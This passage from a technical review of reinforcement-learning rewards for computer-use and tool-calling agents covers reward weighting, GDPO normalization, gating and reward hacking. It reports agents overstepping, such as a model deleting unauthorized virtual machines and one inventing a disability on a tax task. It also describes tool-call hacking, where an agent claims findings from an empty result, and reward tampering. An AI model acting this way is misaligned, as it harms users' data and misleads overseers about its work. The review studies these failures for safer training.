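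The annotators changed 34 outcome judgements after seeing the verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes corrected real oversights, such as one annotator's decision to pass an agent that found the right transit maps but never gave the user the list. Others may reflect deference to the verifier, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The outside annotators agreed with each other less about execution than about outcomes, so a reward term for execution is likely to be noisier. The verifier is strict about outcomes. In the in-house set, it accepted 1% of failed attempts but rejected 32% of successful ones. This would protect training from false successes but make rewards rarer. Rosset and colleagues did not train an agent on either score, so it is unknown how much separating the two would improve an agent.

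### Rating intent and efficiency

Sun and colleagues also asked how well successful agents had done their work. For *OSReward*, people rated each successful attempt on two scales.

| Rating | Alignment with the user's intent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every action serves the task, and nothing else changes | Close to an expert's path |
| 0.5 | One or two stray actions with negligible or reversed effects, such as briefly archiving an email | Some redundancy or trial and error |
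| 0 | A lasting change the user did not want, such as deleting mail the agent only had to read | Mostly repetition, failed tries or long detours |

Of the 440 successful attempts, 380 got full marks for alignment and 59 got half marks. Sun and colleagues removed the one attempt that got zero because they considered it a safety concern, which left 439. About 13% of these therefore included a minor stray action, and lasting harm was very rare. But without the removed attempt, the benchmark can't test whether a judge would notice the most serious side effects.

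Alignment is especially hard for models to rate. Each score below is a judge's accuracy averaged over the rating levels, so a judge that always gives the same rating scores 50%. For efficiency, ratings of 0 and 0.5 count as one level.

| Judge | Alignment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.6% | 71.4% |

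A judge loses credit for its ratings if it mistakes a success for a failure, so scores can fall below 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge of success, scored hardly better on alignment than a judge that always gave the same rating. The judges tended to give full marks almost regardless of what the agent had done. This would not show up in simple accuracy, because a judge that always gave full marks would be right 87% of the time.

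The judges were slightly better at ranking attempts, which matters more for GRPO. Even so, the best score, averaged over both scales, was 66.7%, where chance is 50%. Efficiency is easier to reward without a judge, because the harness can count steps. If the developer has access to the application's state, a script that compares it before and after the attempt would probably detect side effects more reliably than these judges.

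These ratings also apply only to successful attempts. In the lamp group, neither the agent that cancelled the 3 March order nor the one that stopped without saving would get an alignment rating. A training reward for side effects would have to cover failed attempts too.

### RUBAS: training with separate safety terms

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained agents on four reward terms. Their agents call software functions, known as tools, instead of operating a screen, and each conversation has at most four turns. The terms cover which tools the agent uses, the values it passes to them (argument safety), the safety of its final response, and helpfulness. The reward is their weighted average:

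$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i-1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here pᵢ is the weighted share of criteria for term i that the agent meets, and wᵢ is the weight of that term. A separate model judges whether the agent refused a request, and fixed rules check every other criterion. The weights depend on the kind of request. Helpfulness has a weight of 3 out of 4.5 for harmless requests and a weight of 0 for harmful ones.

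The weights determine how much harm a success can make up for. For legitimate but risky requests, they are 2.5 for tool use, 2 for argument safety, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. Suppose the lamp agent works through tools, and its two tool-use criteria are that it changes the address and that it does not cancel an order. A clean success earns 1. A success that also cancels the gift meets only one of the criteria, so its tool-use term is 0 and its total is 0.71. An agent that safely refuses the whole task earns 0.12. If the developer makes the ban on cancelling non-negotiable, breaking it gives the entire tool-use term a penalty score. With a penalty score of −1, the harmful success drops to 0.41, still well above the refusal.

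Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with two coarser rewards, using GRPO for all three. The rule reward mainly checks whether the agent used safe tools or refused, depending on the request. The guard reward uses a model's single verdict of safe or unsafe. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. Usefulness is accuracy on a function-calling benchmark.

| Model | Training | Average risk | Usefulness |
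|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| | Rule reward | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| | Guard reward | 26.0% | 79.2% |
| | RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| | Rule reward | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| | Guard reward | 27.7% | 82.3% |
| | RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| | Rule reward | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| | Guard reward | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| | RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% |

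RUBAS clearly reduced risk on the smallest Qwen model, but usefulness fell by about 4 points. On the 14-billion-parameter model, its lead over the rule reward was only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Safety scores need a measure of usefulness beside them. In the GLM results, agents trained with either of the coarser rewards broke down into repetitive text or stopped calling tools, yet they appeared safer. The same happened with two more random seeds.

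Loye and colleagues also removed one reward term at a time. Without the response term, the safety score (100% minus average risk) fell from 84.1% to 72.1%, and without the tool-use term it fell to 78.4%. Removing the helpfulness term lowered usefulness by 2.1 points. Removing the argument safety term raised the safety score to 90.3% and lowered usefulness by 3.8 points, so despite its name, this term mostly helped the agent use its tools correctly.

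In one test case, which resembles the cancelled gift, a user asks the agent to "clear unnecessary files" without saying which ones. Most of the agents trained in other ways deleted files, while the RUBAS agent asked for confirmation. However, the training scenarios are synthetic, and Loye and colleagues say the method still needs testing with live tools and real instructions. Their results show that separate safety terms can work for tool calls, but not how well they would work for an agent that has to recognize a dangerous button on a screen.

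### Reports of agents that overstepped

AI companies have recently reported similar mistakes by released models. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI says that on coding tasks the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one internal case, a user authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working copies of code.

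Other incidents were probably plain errors. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers in July. According to The Decoder, OpenAI traced "a handful" of file deletions to a faulty command. The model tried to change the location of a temporary folder and accidentally erased the user's home directory. A penalty for side effects could discourage both kinds of behaviour, since it depends on the damage, not the reason for it.

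These cases involve code and command lines, but graphical interfaces have similar problems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers "overly agentic behavior" in graphical interfaces under the same heading as reward hacking, another name for reward gaming. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 90 desktop tasks designed to provoke overreach. On average, the models pursued the goal inappropriately in 80.8% of cases. One agent, for example, invented a disability to reduce a user's taxes. The rate would be much lower on ordinary tasks. Smaller models seemed safer only because they often failed to carry out the harmful action.

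A reward that counts only success would not discourage this behaviour, but vague instructions, misread screens and gaps in safety training could also produce it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic as saying that its standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings". That finding concerned users who deliberately misused the model, but the same weakness could affect ordinary tasks.

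To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would have to train the same interface agent with and without a penalty for side effects, then compare the damage and the success rate. Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 can't isolate it, because successive models differ in much more than their reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on accidental data destruction and on asking users for confirmation during computer use, but readers can't tell from a safety test what the training reward included.

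## Combining several reward terms into one training signal

A developer can score success, speed and side effects separately, but the training update needs a single number for each trajectory or step. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

where r_k is the score on term k and w_k is its weight.

### Weights as an exchange rate

The weights set how much of one term is worth giving up for another. Suppose a success earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.02, so that a failure lowers the total as much as 50 extra steps. This is harmless on the 12-step lamp task, where a clean success still earns 0.76. On a 250-step task, though, a success totals 1 − 5 = −4, while an agent that stops at once loses only 0.02. Lowering the penalty to 0.002 per step makes success worthwhile again, but a full attempt still loses 0.5 in penalties. If failed attempts are as long as successful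 ones, the agent gains from trying only when its chance of success is above about 50%.

In GUI-C², the zooming click model, Li and colleagues use a reward that weights format at 0.1, the click at 0.6 and the overlap between predicted and annotated boxes at 0.3. Within the click term, hitting the target has a weight of 0.6 and distance 0.4. A hit therefore adds 0.36 to the reward and a perfect box adds 0.30, so a better box alone can't make up for a missed click.

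### What GRPO does to the sum

When GRPO normalizes the total rewards, the attempts in a group keep their order. However, *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a plain sum in effect weights each term by its standard deviation within the group, so terms that vary more have more influence. For a success reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half the attempts succeed, 0.33 if one in eight does, and 0 if they all fail.

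When every attempt in a group fails, a minor reward term can alone determine the advantages, just as a one-step difference in speed can when every attempt succeeds. If seven attempts at the lamp task scroll until the step limit and an eighth gives up early, any step penalty, however small, gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that dividing by the standard deviation can let a small reward term ruin an agent. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model in the household simulation ALFWorld, earned 10 for completing a task. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, rewarded improvements in how well it predicted what it would see next. The agent learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly, and its success rate ended at 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without the prediction term. Weights of 0.01 and 0.03 led to the same collapse. When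 Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%, about the same as an agent trained that way without the prediction term (52.6%).

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how many terms an attempt satisfied. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two attempts and two terms, each term worth 0 or 1. GRPO gives the attempts advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so an attempt that satisfies both terms gets no larger an advantage than one that satisfies a single term.

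### GDPO: normalizing each term first

Nvidia researchers published GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) in January 2026. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also rescaled rewards by their variance to stop one objective from crowding out the others. GDPO computes a separate advantage for each term and then adds them up:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k\, A_{i,k}$$

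Here μ_k and σ_k are the group's mean and standard deviation for term k. The last stage, batch scaling, subtracts the training batch's mean of A and divides by the batch's standard deviation of A, so that adding terms doesn't make the updates larger. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

| Terms satisfied by the two attempts | GRPO | GDPO before batch scaling |
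|---|---|---|
| None and one | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| None and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| One and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

These figures use G − 1 in the standard deviation. Using G would turn 0.71 into 1 and 1.41 into 2.

GDPO doesn't recover every difference between attempts. Liu and colleagues give an example of three attempts that score (1, 1, 0) on one term and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three attempts an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although the paper says its advantages would be nonzero. Each attempt's score on one term is 1 minus its score on the other, so the normalized values cancel exactly.

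### How much GDPO gains

Liu and colleagues first trained small language models to call software functions, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. They trained each model five times with GRPO and five times with GDPO, then averaged the results for each method. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9%, but the share of correctly formatted answers barely changed. On tasks with several turns, the part of this test closest to an interface agent's work, all the trained models scored below 5%.

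They also tried the simpler fix that had worked for Wang's agent, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With this change, the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. Leaving out the division is therefore not a safe default when there are several reward terms.

In the second experiment, models solved mathematics problems and earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table below gives the results on AIME, a competition that had 30 problems in the year the experiment used. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit.

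| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but it never improved on the untrained model's accuracy. It shortened the answers while losing less accuracy than GRPO did. The largest gap, 6.3 points, amounts to about two problems.

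The smallest model's training also became unstable under GRPO. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the model quickly learned to keep its answers short, and correctness dropped at first. After about 400 of the 500 updates, the correctness reward began to decline again under GRPO, and the longest responses grew sharply, while correctness kept rising under GDPO. Liu and colleagues call the decline under GRPO a partial collapse.

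A third experiment, on programming, combined rewards for passing tests, short answers and code that runs without errors. The methods' pass rates were within a percentage point of each other on all four benchmarks. GDPO did better on the secondary terms, lowering the share of overlong answers by 2.7 to 4.1 points and the share of programs with bugs by 0.7 to 2 points.

### What separate normalization costs

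GDPO gives a rare or trivial difference as much influence as an important one. Suppose four of eight lamp attempts succeed, and one attempt takes one step fewer than the other seven. The success term separates successes from failures by 2, while the efficiency term separates the fastest attempt from the others by 3.02. With equal weights, saving one step therefore counts for more than completing the task. The developer can lower the efficiency weight, but the value of a saved step will still vary from group to group.

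Normalizing each reward term separately can be useful when differences in scale are accidental. In *SeGDeP* (2026), which trains a model to mark objects in images, the format reward was typically four to five times as large as either accuracy reward, because one answer could earn several format points. Separate normalization removed that imbalance. But it also removes deliberate differences, such as making success worth five times as much as speed, unless the developer applies the weights again afterwards.

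*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that a plain sum of reward terms can't distinguish attempts with the same total. The paper treats this as a flaw, but it is also the purpose of setting an exchange rate between terms. If a developer has decided that one mistake is as bad as 20 extra steps, an attempt with one more mistake and 20 fewer steps than another should get the same advantage.

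Bai and colleagues point out two further problems. If a term's scores are very uneven, one attempt can receive most of the signal. And if two terms measure nearly the same thing, GDPO counts it twice. A milestone score and a success reward for the lamp task would overlap, since every success also reaches the milestones. Their method spreads the scores more evenly and then removes the correlation between terms.

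Separate normalization has also had negative results in agents. In Wang's household simulation, it prevented the collapse, but the two agents trained this way completed only 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks, while agents without the prediction term completed 40.7% to 48.6%. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, tried four versions on an agent that answers questions by searching, with five reward terms including accuracy, use of evidence and cost. None beat a single combined reward. Verma's explanation is that good searching improved the use of evidence but also raised costs, so the separate advantages partly cancelled and diluted the signal for accuracy. Verma's evidence is weaker because one version crashed, another ran out of memory, and the successful agent also used a different method to keep its choices varied.

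### Counting a term only after success

A gate makes a secondary term count only if the main one is met:

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{main term met}]\; r_{\text{secondary}}$$

If efficiency is the secondary term, an agent gets no reward for failing quickly. The eight failed lamp attempts would all get 0, and giving up early would no longer get an advantage of +2.65.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used a gate to train a judge, not an interface agent. The judge compares two long answers and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before choosing the better one. It earns 1 for the right choice and, only if the choice is right, up to 0.5 more for using suitable search tools. They compared this with three other rewards:

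| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct choice only | The judge avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate |
| Both terms, no gate | The judge searched too much, in training and in testing |
| Gate, with the search term's weight doubled | No significant change in accuracy |

With the gate removed, the judge could collect points for searching even when it chose the wrong answer. An interface agent rewarded for opening relevant pages could likewise collect points while failing its task. The evidence for the first two results is mostly descriptive because the comparison includes reward curves for them but no accuracy figures. For the third result, accuracy was 89.6% with the doubled weight and 86.9% with the original weight, although the paper's main results list 91.3% for the original.

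Liu and colleagues found that a gate can prioritize one reward over another when adjusting the weights fails. Reducing the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly made it do so more often. With a gate that rewarded short answers only if they were correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. However, the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO with the same gate reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of responses over the limit. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects once the gate was in place.

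The condition can be something other than success. Ye and colleagues count a caption's language quality only if its length is close enough to that of a reference caption. *SLIC* (2026), which trains models to tune electronic circuits, combines a gate with separate normalization by comparing performance only among attempts that the simulator could measure. A developer could likewise compare the speed of successful lamp attempts only with each other. With equal weights, in a group of two successes and two failures, the faster success would get +2 and each failure −1, while the slower success would get 0, even if it took only one extra step.

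But gating on success removes any credit or blame that depends on how an attempt failed. It is therefore unsuitable for milestones, which are meant to distinguish better failures from worse ones, and for a penalty on cancelled orders.

### Fading a term out or sending it to its own tokens

A developer can also change a term's weight over time. ADMIRE gradually reduces the weight of its milestone reward, so partial credit matters most early in training, when successes are rare. Gating the milestone reward would instead remove that credit from the start.

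Fading has to happen early enough, however, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a falling weight. When Wang slowly faded the prediction term, the agent began to fail while the weight was still about 0.07, and it didn't recover after the weight reached zero. A faster schedule avoided the collapse by removing the term before the decline, but it ended with 40.1% success, below the 49.5% achieved without the term.

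Other schedules change the weights as training progresses. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) phases in a penalty for long answers. *SAW* (2026) adapts the weights to the stage of training, because correctness can level off early while the format score is still changing.

GUI-C² avoids combining some of its rewards at all. The model first predicts a click and a box on the full screenshot. If the box is small, the system zooms in around the click and the model predicts again, up to twice. Let S_t be the quality of the click at stage t and S_best the best quality at any earlier stage. The extra reward for a zoomed stage is

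$$\tilde R_t = S_t + \beta^{+}\max(S_t - S_{\text{best}}, 0) - \beta^{-}\max(S_{\text{best}} - S_t, 0)$$

The two β values set how much an improvement adds to the reward and how much a deterioration subtracts from it. If both were 0.5, a second click that raised the quality from 0.5 to 0.9 would get a reward of 1.1, and one that lowered it to 0.2 would get 0.05. Li and colleagues compare this reward only with rewards from the same stage of other attempts, and apply the resulting advantage only to the tokens the model wrote at that stage. A poor second prediction therefore doesn't lower the stage reward for a good first one.

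StainFlow is a partial version of this idea, since it normalizes success and step scores separately but adds them before updating each step. Full separation works best when a stage has its own measurable result. It would be harder to apply to a choice whose effects appear many steps later, such as which order to open. Li and colleagues also don't test GUI-C² with only the stage rewards removed, so it is unknown how much those rewards contribute to its accuracy.

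### Four runs under three designs

In this comparison, success at the lamp task adds 1 to the reward, and cancelling any order subtracts 0.3. Finishing early adds an efficiency bonus of 0.2 × (1 − T/30), where T is the number of steps in the run and 30 is the limit. The gated design counts the bonus and the penalty only if the run succeeds. The separate normalization column weights the terms equally and shows figures before batch scaling, which wouldn't change the ranking. The other two columns show the total reward, followed by the advantage in brackets. All standard deviations use G as the divisor.

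| Run | Steps | Plain sum | Separate normalization | Gate on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the right address, nothing else | 12 | 1.12 (+1.27) | +1.62 | 1.12 (+1.30) |
| Changed the right address but cancelled the gift | 15 | 0.80 (+0.64) | −1.30 | 0.80 (+0.65) |
| Filled in the right form, stopped without saving | 10 | 0.13 (−0.68) | +0.23 | 0 (−0.97) |
| Cancelled the 3 March order and stopped | 6 | −0.14 (−1.23) | −0.55 | 0 (−0.97) |

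Separate normalization moves the run that cancelled the gift from second place to last, behind a run that both cancelled an order and failed. The gift run took nine more steps, a difference worth only 0.06 in the plain sum. After normalization, that difference is worth 2.75, more than the 2 points that separate success from failure. Applying weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the normalized terms for success, efficiency and safety would restore the plain sum's order.

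The gate leaves the top two runs in place but ties the bottom two, so training penalizes an unsaved form as much as a cancelled order. Under both the plain sum and the gate, the run that cancelled the gift still gets a positive advantage, which makes the cancelling click more likely. In the plain sum, that advantage turns negative only if the penalty exceeds about 0.94, nearly the value of a success.

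Another option is to reverse the gate for safety, so that success counts only if the agent cancelled nothing, and every cancellation subtracts 0.3 from the reward whether or not the task succeeds. If the efficiency bonus still requires a success that counts, the four advantages become +1.69, −0.74, −0.22 and −0.74. The harmless failure now ranks above both runs that cancelled an order. This design depends heavily on an accurate check for cancelled orders, because a false alarm would give a clean success the same reward as the worst runs in the group.

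## How reward terms are gamed or mis-specified

Training raises the score the developer has chosen, with one term or many. Whether the agent also becomes more useful depends on how closely that score matches what the user wants.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the training score the proxy reward and what people actually want the true reward. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average amounts of each that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

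$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Moving from π to π′ then improves the score but makes the work worse.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its true reward is 1 for each room it cleans. If the proxy reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. If the proxy covers the attic and the bedroom, no fixed list of rooms scores more than another list that is worth more.

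But trained agents act with some randomness, which makes reversals much harder to avoid. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 from the second proxy and is worth 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores lower on the proxy, at 0.9, but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all random policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

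The four lamp milestones can also be gamed, even though every success scores more than every failure. An agent that always fills in the right form but never saves it averages 0.75, while one that saves the right address half the time and reaches no milestones the rest of the time averages 0.5.

This standard is strict because a reward fails it if a bad trade exists, even if training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. In some such cases, the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapses.

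Reward gaming happens when an agent learns to earn reward in a way that does not serve the task. A reward can also be mis-specified without any agent exploiting it. For example, if it gives nothing for a correct solution, training pushes the agent in the wrong direction. Developers often have to balance these two faults, since a stricter check closes loopholes but may also reject more correct solutions.

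### Valid solutions that earn nothing

Accepting only one route to the goal can make a reward hard to game. Wang and colleagues measured the downside of this restriction in their phone simulator. They prepared a reference sequence of operations for each of 192 kinds of task. An attempt received a reward of 1 only if it reached the goal using the same operations on the same targets in the same order as the reference. The agent could still take other routes, but it received no reward for them.

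| Training | Successes out of 465 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 38.7% |
| Reward for any successful route | 240 | 51.6% |
| Reward for the reference route only | 191 | 41.1% |

Training with the ordinary reward added 60 successes, and training with the narrow one added 11. The gap between the two trained agents is more than three times its standard error if the test attempts are treated as independent.

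One group of eight attempts at deleting an alarm shows how the narrow reward does its damage. Seven attempts succeeded, each in three actions. Six of them deleted the alarm through its edit sheet, and one used a long press, which was the reference route. The narrow reward therefore gave one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125. Wang and colleagues use G − 1 in the standard deviation, so

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2}{7}} \approx 0.3536$$

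The long press gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.3536, or +2.475, and every other attempt gets −0.125 / 0.3536, or −0.354. If every successful route earns 1, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is still 0.3536.

| Attempts | Advantage, any route | Advantage, reference route only |
|---|---|---|
| Six deletions through the edit sheet | +0.354 | −0.354 |
| One deletion by long press | +0.354 | +2.475 |
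| One failure | −2.475 | −0.354 |

Under the narrow reward, the six correct deletions get exactly the same advantage as the failure.

In other groups, the narrow reward removed the signal. On a question about driving costs, the agent succeeded in six of eight attempts by clicking before it typed, whereas the reference typed directly. All eight attempts earned 0, so the agent learned nothing from the difference between the successes and the failures. Over the whole run, 600 of 1,536 training attempts reached the goal but only 333 earned a reward, so 45% of the successes counted as failures. In two of the 16 training steps, no group gave any signal.

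Wrongly scoring valid attempts as zero did much less harm in Yuan and colleagues' click training, where the errors probably averaged out. Here, each kind of task has one reference, so the same valid routes score zero every time. The loss may differ in size under rewards that credit each matching action separately, because those give partial credit to an attempt that leaves the reference route.

### Rewarding activity instead of progress

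Rewarding visible changes, such as a new page or an edited form, would let a developer avoid prescribing the steps an agent takes, but it would also reward changes that don't advance the task. An agent would earn as much for changing the address on the wrong order as on the right one. It could also collect reward repeatedly by typing and deleting the same postcode.

In an appendix to their work on artificial websites, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to measure progress. The first counted visible changes, the second asked a language model to judge partial completion from the rendered pages, and the third used their database checks. They applied all three to attempts by partly trained agents and tested how well the final score predicted success. One of their measures is the high-progress failure rate,

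$$P(\text{task failed} \mid \text{final progress} > 0.8)$$

Visible changes predicted success least well. Many attempts scored highly for clicking, typing and moving between pages even though the database did not meet the task's conditions. The language model predicted success better, but it overrated attempts where the page looked right but a hidden field was wrong. The database checks predicted success best and had the lowest high-progress failure rate.

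This ranking is plausible, but the comparison favours the database checks because the software derives them from the same condition that defines success. The 0.8 threshold can also miss high-progress failures. In the mouse-buying task, an attempt that passes four of five equally weighted checks scores exactly 0.8, so it isn't counted as one.

Zhang and colleagues say that a progress score of 0.7 corresponds to a success rate of about 70%. This calibration is hard to reconcile with their description of each check as a necessary condition. If those conditions still had to hold at the end, any score below 1 would mean failure. Some checks may stop passing when the task succeeds, for example because placing an order empties the cart, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

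The study also doesn't show the effect of training an agent on the two weaker scores. Those scores would probably be wrong more often, since training would favor whatever behavior scored highly. Even database checks can mislead on a badly built site. On the sites Zhang and colleagues had not repaired, dense rewards could lead to more attempts that scored highly and then failed.

### Terms that pull in opposite directions

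Two reasonable reward terms can conflict even when they seem to measure the same skill. A model that predicts a box around a button can be rewarded when the centre of its box falls on the button, or for how closely its box overlaps the correct one. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on each reward separately.

| Reward | Size of predicted boxes | Hit accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
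| Hit | Shrank | Rose | Fell later in training |
| Overlap | Grew | Fell | Rose |

Geometry accounts for part of this. A box centred on the "Change address" button has an overlap of 0.64 if it is 20% too small in each dimension, and 0.69 if it is 20% too large. A model that is unsure of the button's size therefore scores slightly higher by drawing a larger box.

The two rewards can also rank predictions differently. A centred box of 30 by 20 pixels is a hit, but its overlap is only 0.125. A box of 240 by 40 pixels, centred 65 pixels to the right, has an overlap of 0.47, but its centre is outside the button, so the click would miss. Training on overlap favours the second box.

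Zhou and colleagues describe both results as reward hacking. But a shrinking box doesn't harm an agent that only clicks, as long as the box's centre stays on the button. The overlap reward does harm the agent by lowering its accuracy, which is consistent with GTA1's lower scores when its developers added an overlap term.

Training on both rewards together did not fully solve the problem, because one could still dominate. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a third term that compares the four edges of the predicted box with the correct ones:

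$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\sum_{k=1}^{4} 1/c_k}, \qquad c_k = 1 - \frac{e_k}{L_k}$$

Here e_k is the distance between the predicted and correct positions of edge k, and L_k is the width or height of the screen. Adding this term improved both accuracy and overlap. When the researchers used it alone, the model failed to produce output in the correct format. They suspect the term gives too much reward to poor predictions. In the lamp example, a box of the right size around "Cancel order", 140 pixels from the correct position on a screen 1,280 pixels wide, would still earn 0.94.

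### Going through the motions

A reward can check that the agent took a step without checking that the step served its purpose. Research agents, which answer questions by calling search tools, provide a clear example. Their developers commonly combine a format term with a term for the final answer:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

Neither term depends on whether the agent used what the tool returned. An agent that already remembers the answer can run a pointless search and still earn full reward. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking.

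After retraining with a larger set of tools, the existing research agent DeepResearcher made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which reads the pages the search finds. In another test, a tool returned only the word "content" in place of its usual text. The agent wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next check.

The uneven use of tools is weaker evidence of gaming than the blanked result, because search extracts might often have been enough to answer the question. But Ma and colleagues show only one step from the blanked-result test, and they say the behaviour was consistent across questions without reporting how often it occurred.

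One solution requires the agent to state at each step whether the last result was helpful and, if so, to cite it. The agent could cite a result correctly without relying on it, so the training software sometimes replaces the cited text with something irrelevant. The more this lowers the agent's probability of calling the result helpful, the more reward the agent earns. Another reward term depends on whether a model judges that the cited evidence supports the final answer.

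A judge model marked 67.2% of the new agent's answers correct on the HotpotQA benchmark, against 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the scores were 78.0% and 67.4%. The new agent's initial training on examples by GPT-5 gave only 45.5% and 41.9%, so the rewards probably mattered a great deal. But the rewards can't guarantee that the agent relies on its sources, because it could answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to support the answer.

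Interface agents could learn a similar habit. If a judge rewards the lamp agent for scrolling up to check the saved address, the agent may learn to scroll up and then stop, regardless of what the page shows. A developer could test this by putting a wrong address on that screen and seeing whether the agent corrects it.

### Success rewards have loopholes too

A single success reward avoids many of these problems, but agents can game it too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a check of the final result doesn't cover how the model reached it. A careful solution and a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same reward, and training may favour the guess if it is easier to learn.

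If the lamp agent can't tell which of the two orders is from 3 March, it can change the address on one at random and succeed half the time. If it changes the address on both, a script that checks only the 3 March order gives it a reward of 1 every time, even though the other order, the gift, goes to the wrong house. A milestone for opening the right order would not prevent this, because the agent opens both orders.

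An agent can also interfere with the check itself, which researchers call reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking, and the 2026 survey lists rewritten tests and altered logs as examples. Agents that control a whole desktop may have more opportunities to tamper than agents confined to one web page, since they might be able to reach the files or settings that the verifier reads.

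Extra reward terms can cover some of these gaps, but each new term also has to measure something correctly, or it may open a new loophole.

### MONA: approval without hindsight

Some forms of gaming take several steps. Suppose a model judges the lamp task from the last screenshot. The agent changes the address on the newer order, which is the wrong one, then scrolls until the order date is out of view. The judge would reject the result if the date were visible, and scrolling alone earns nothing. Together, the two steps earn a reward of 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning makes both more likely.

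Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary for the reward but neither is enough alone. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each step learns from. Ordinary training adjusts an action to increase the reward at that step plus all later rewards. MONA uses only

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

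where r_t^I is the immediate reward at step t and r_t^A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, but must not base the estimate on what actually happened next.

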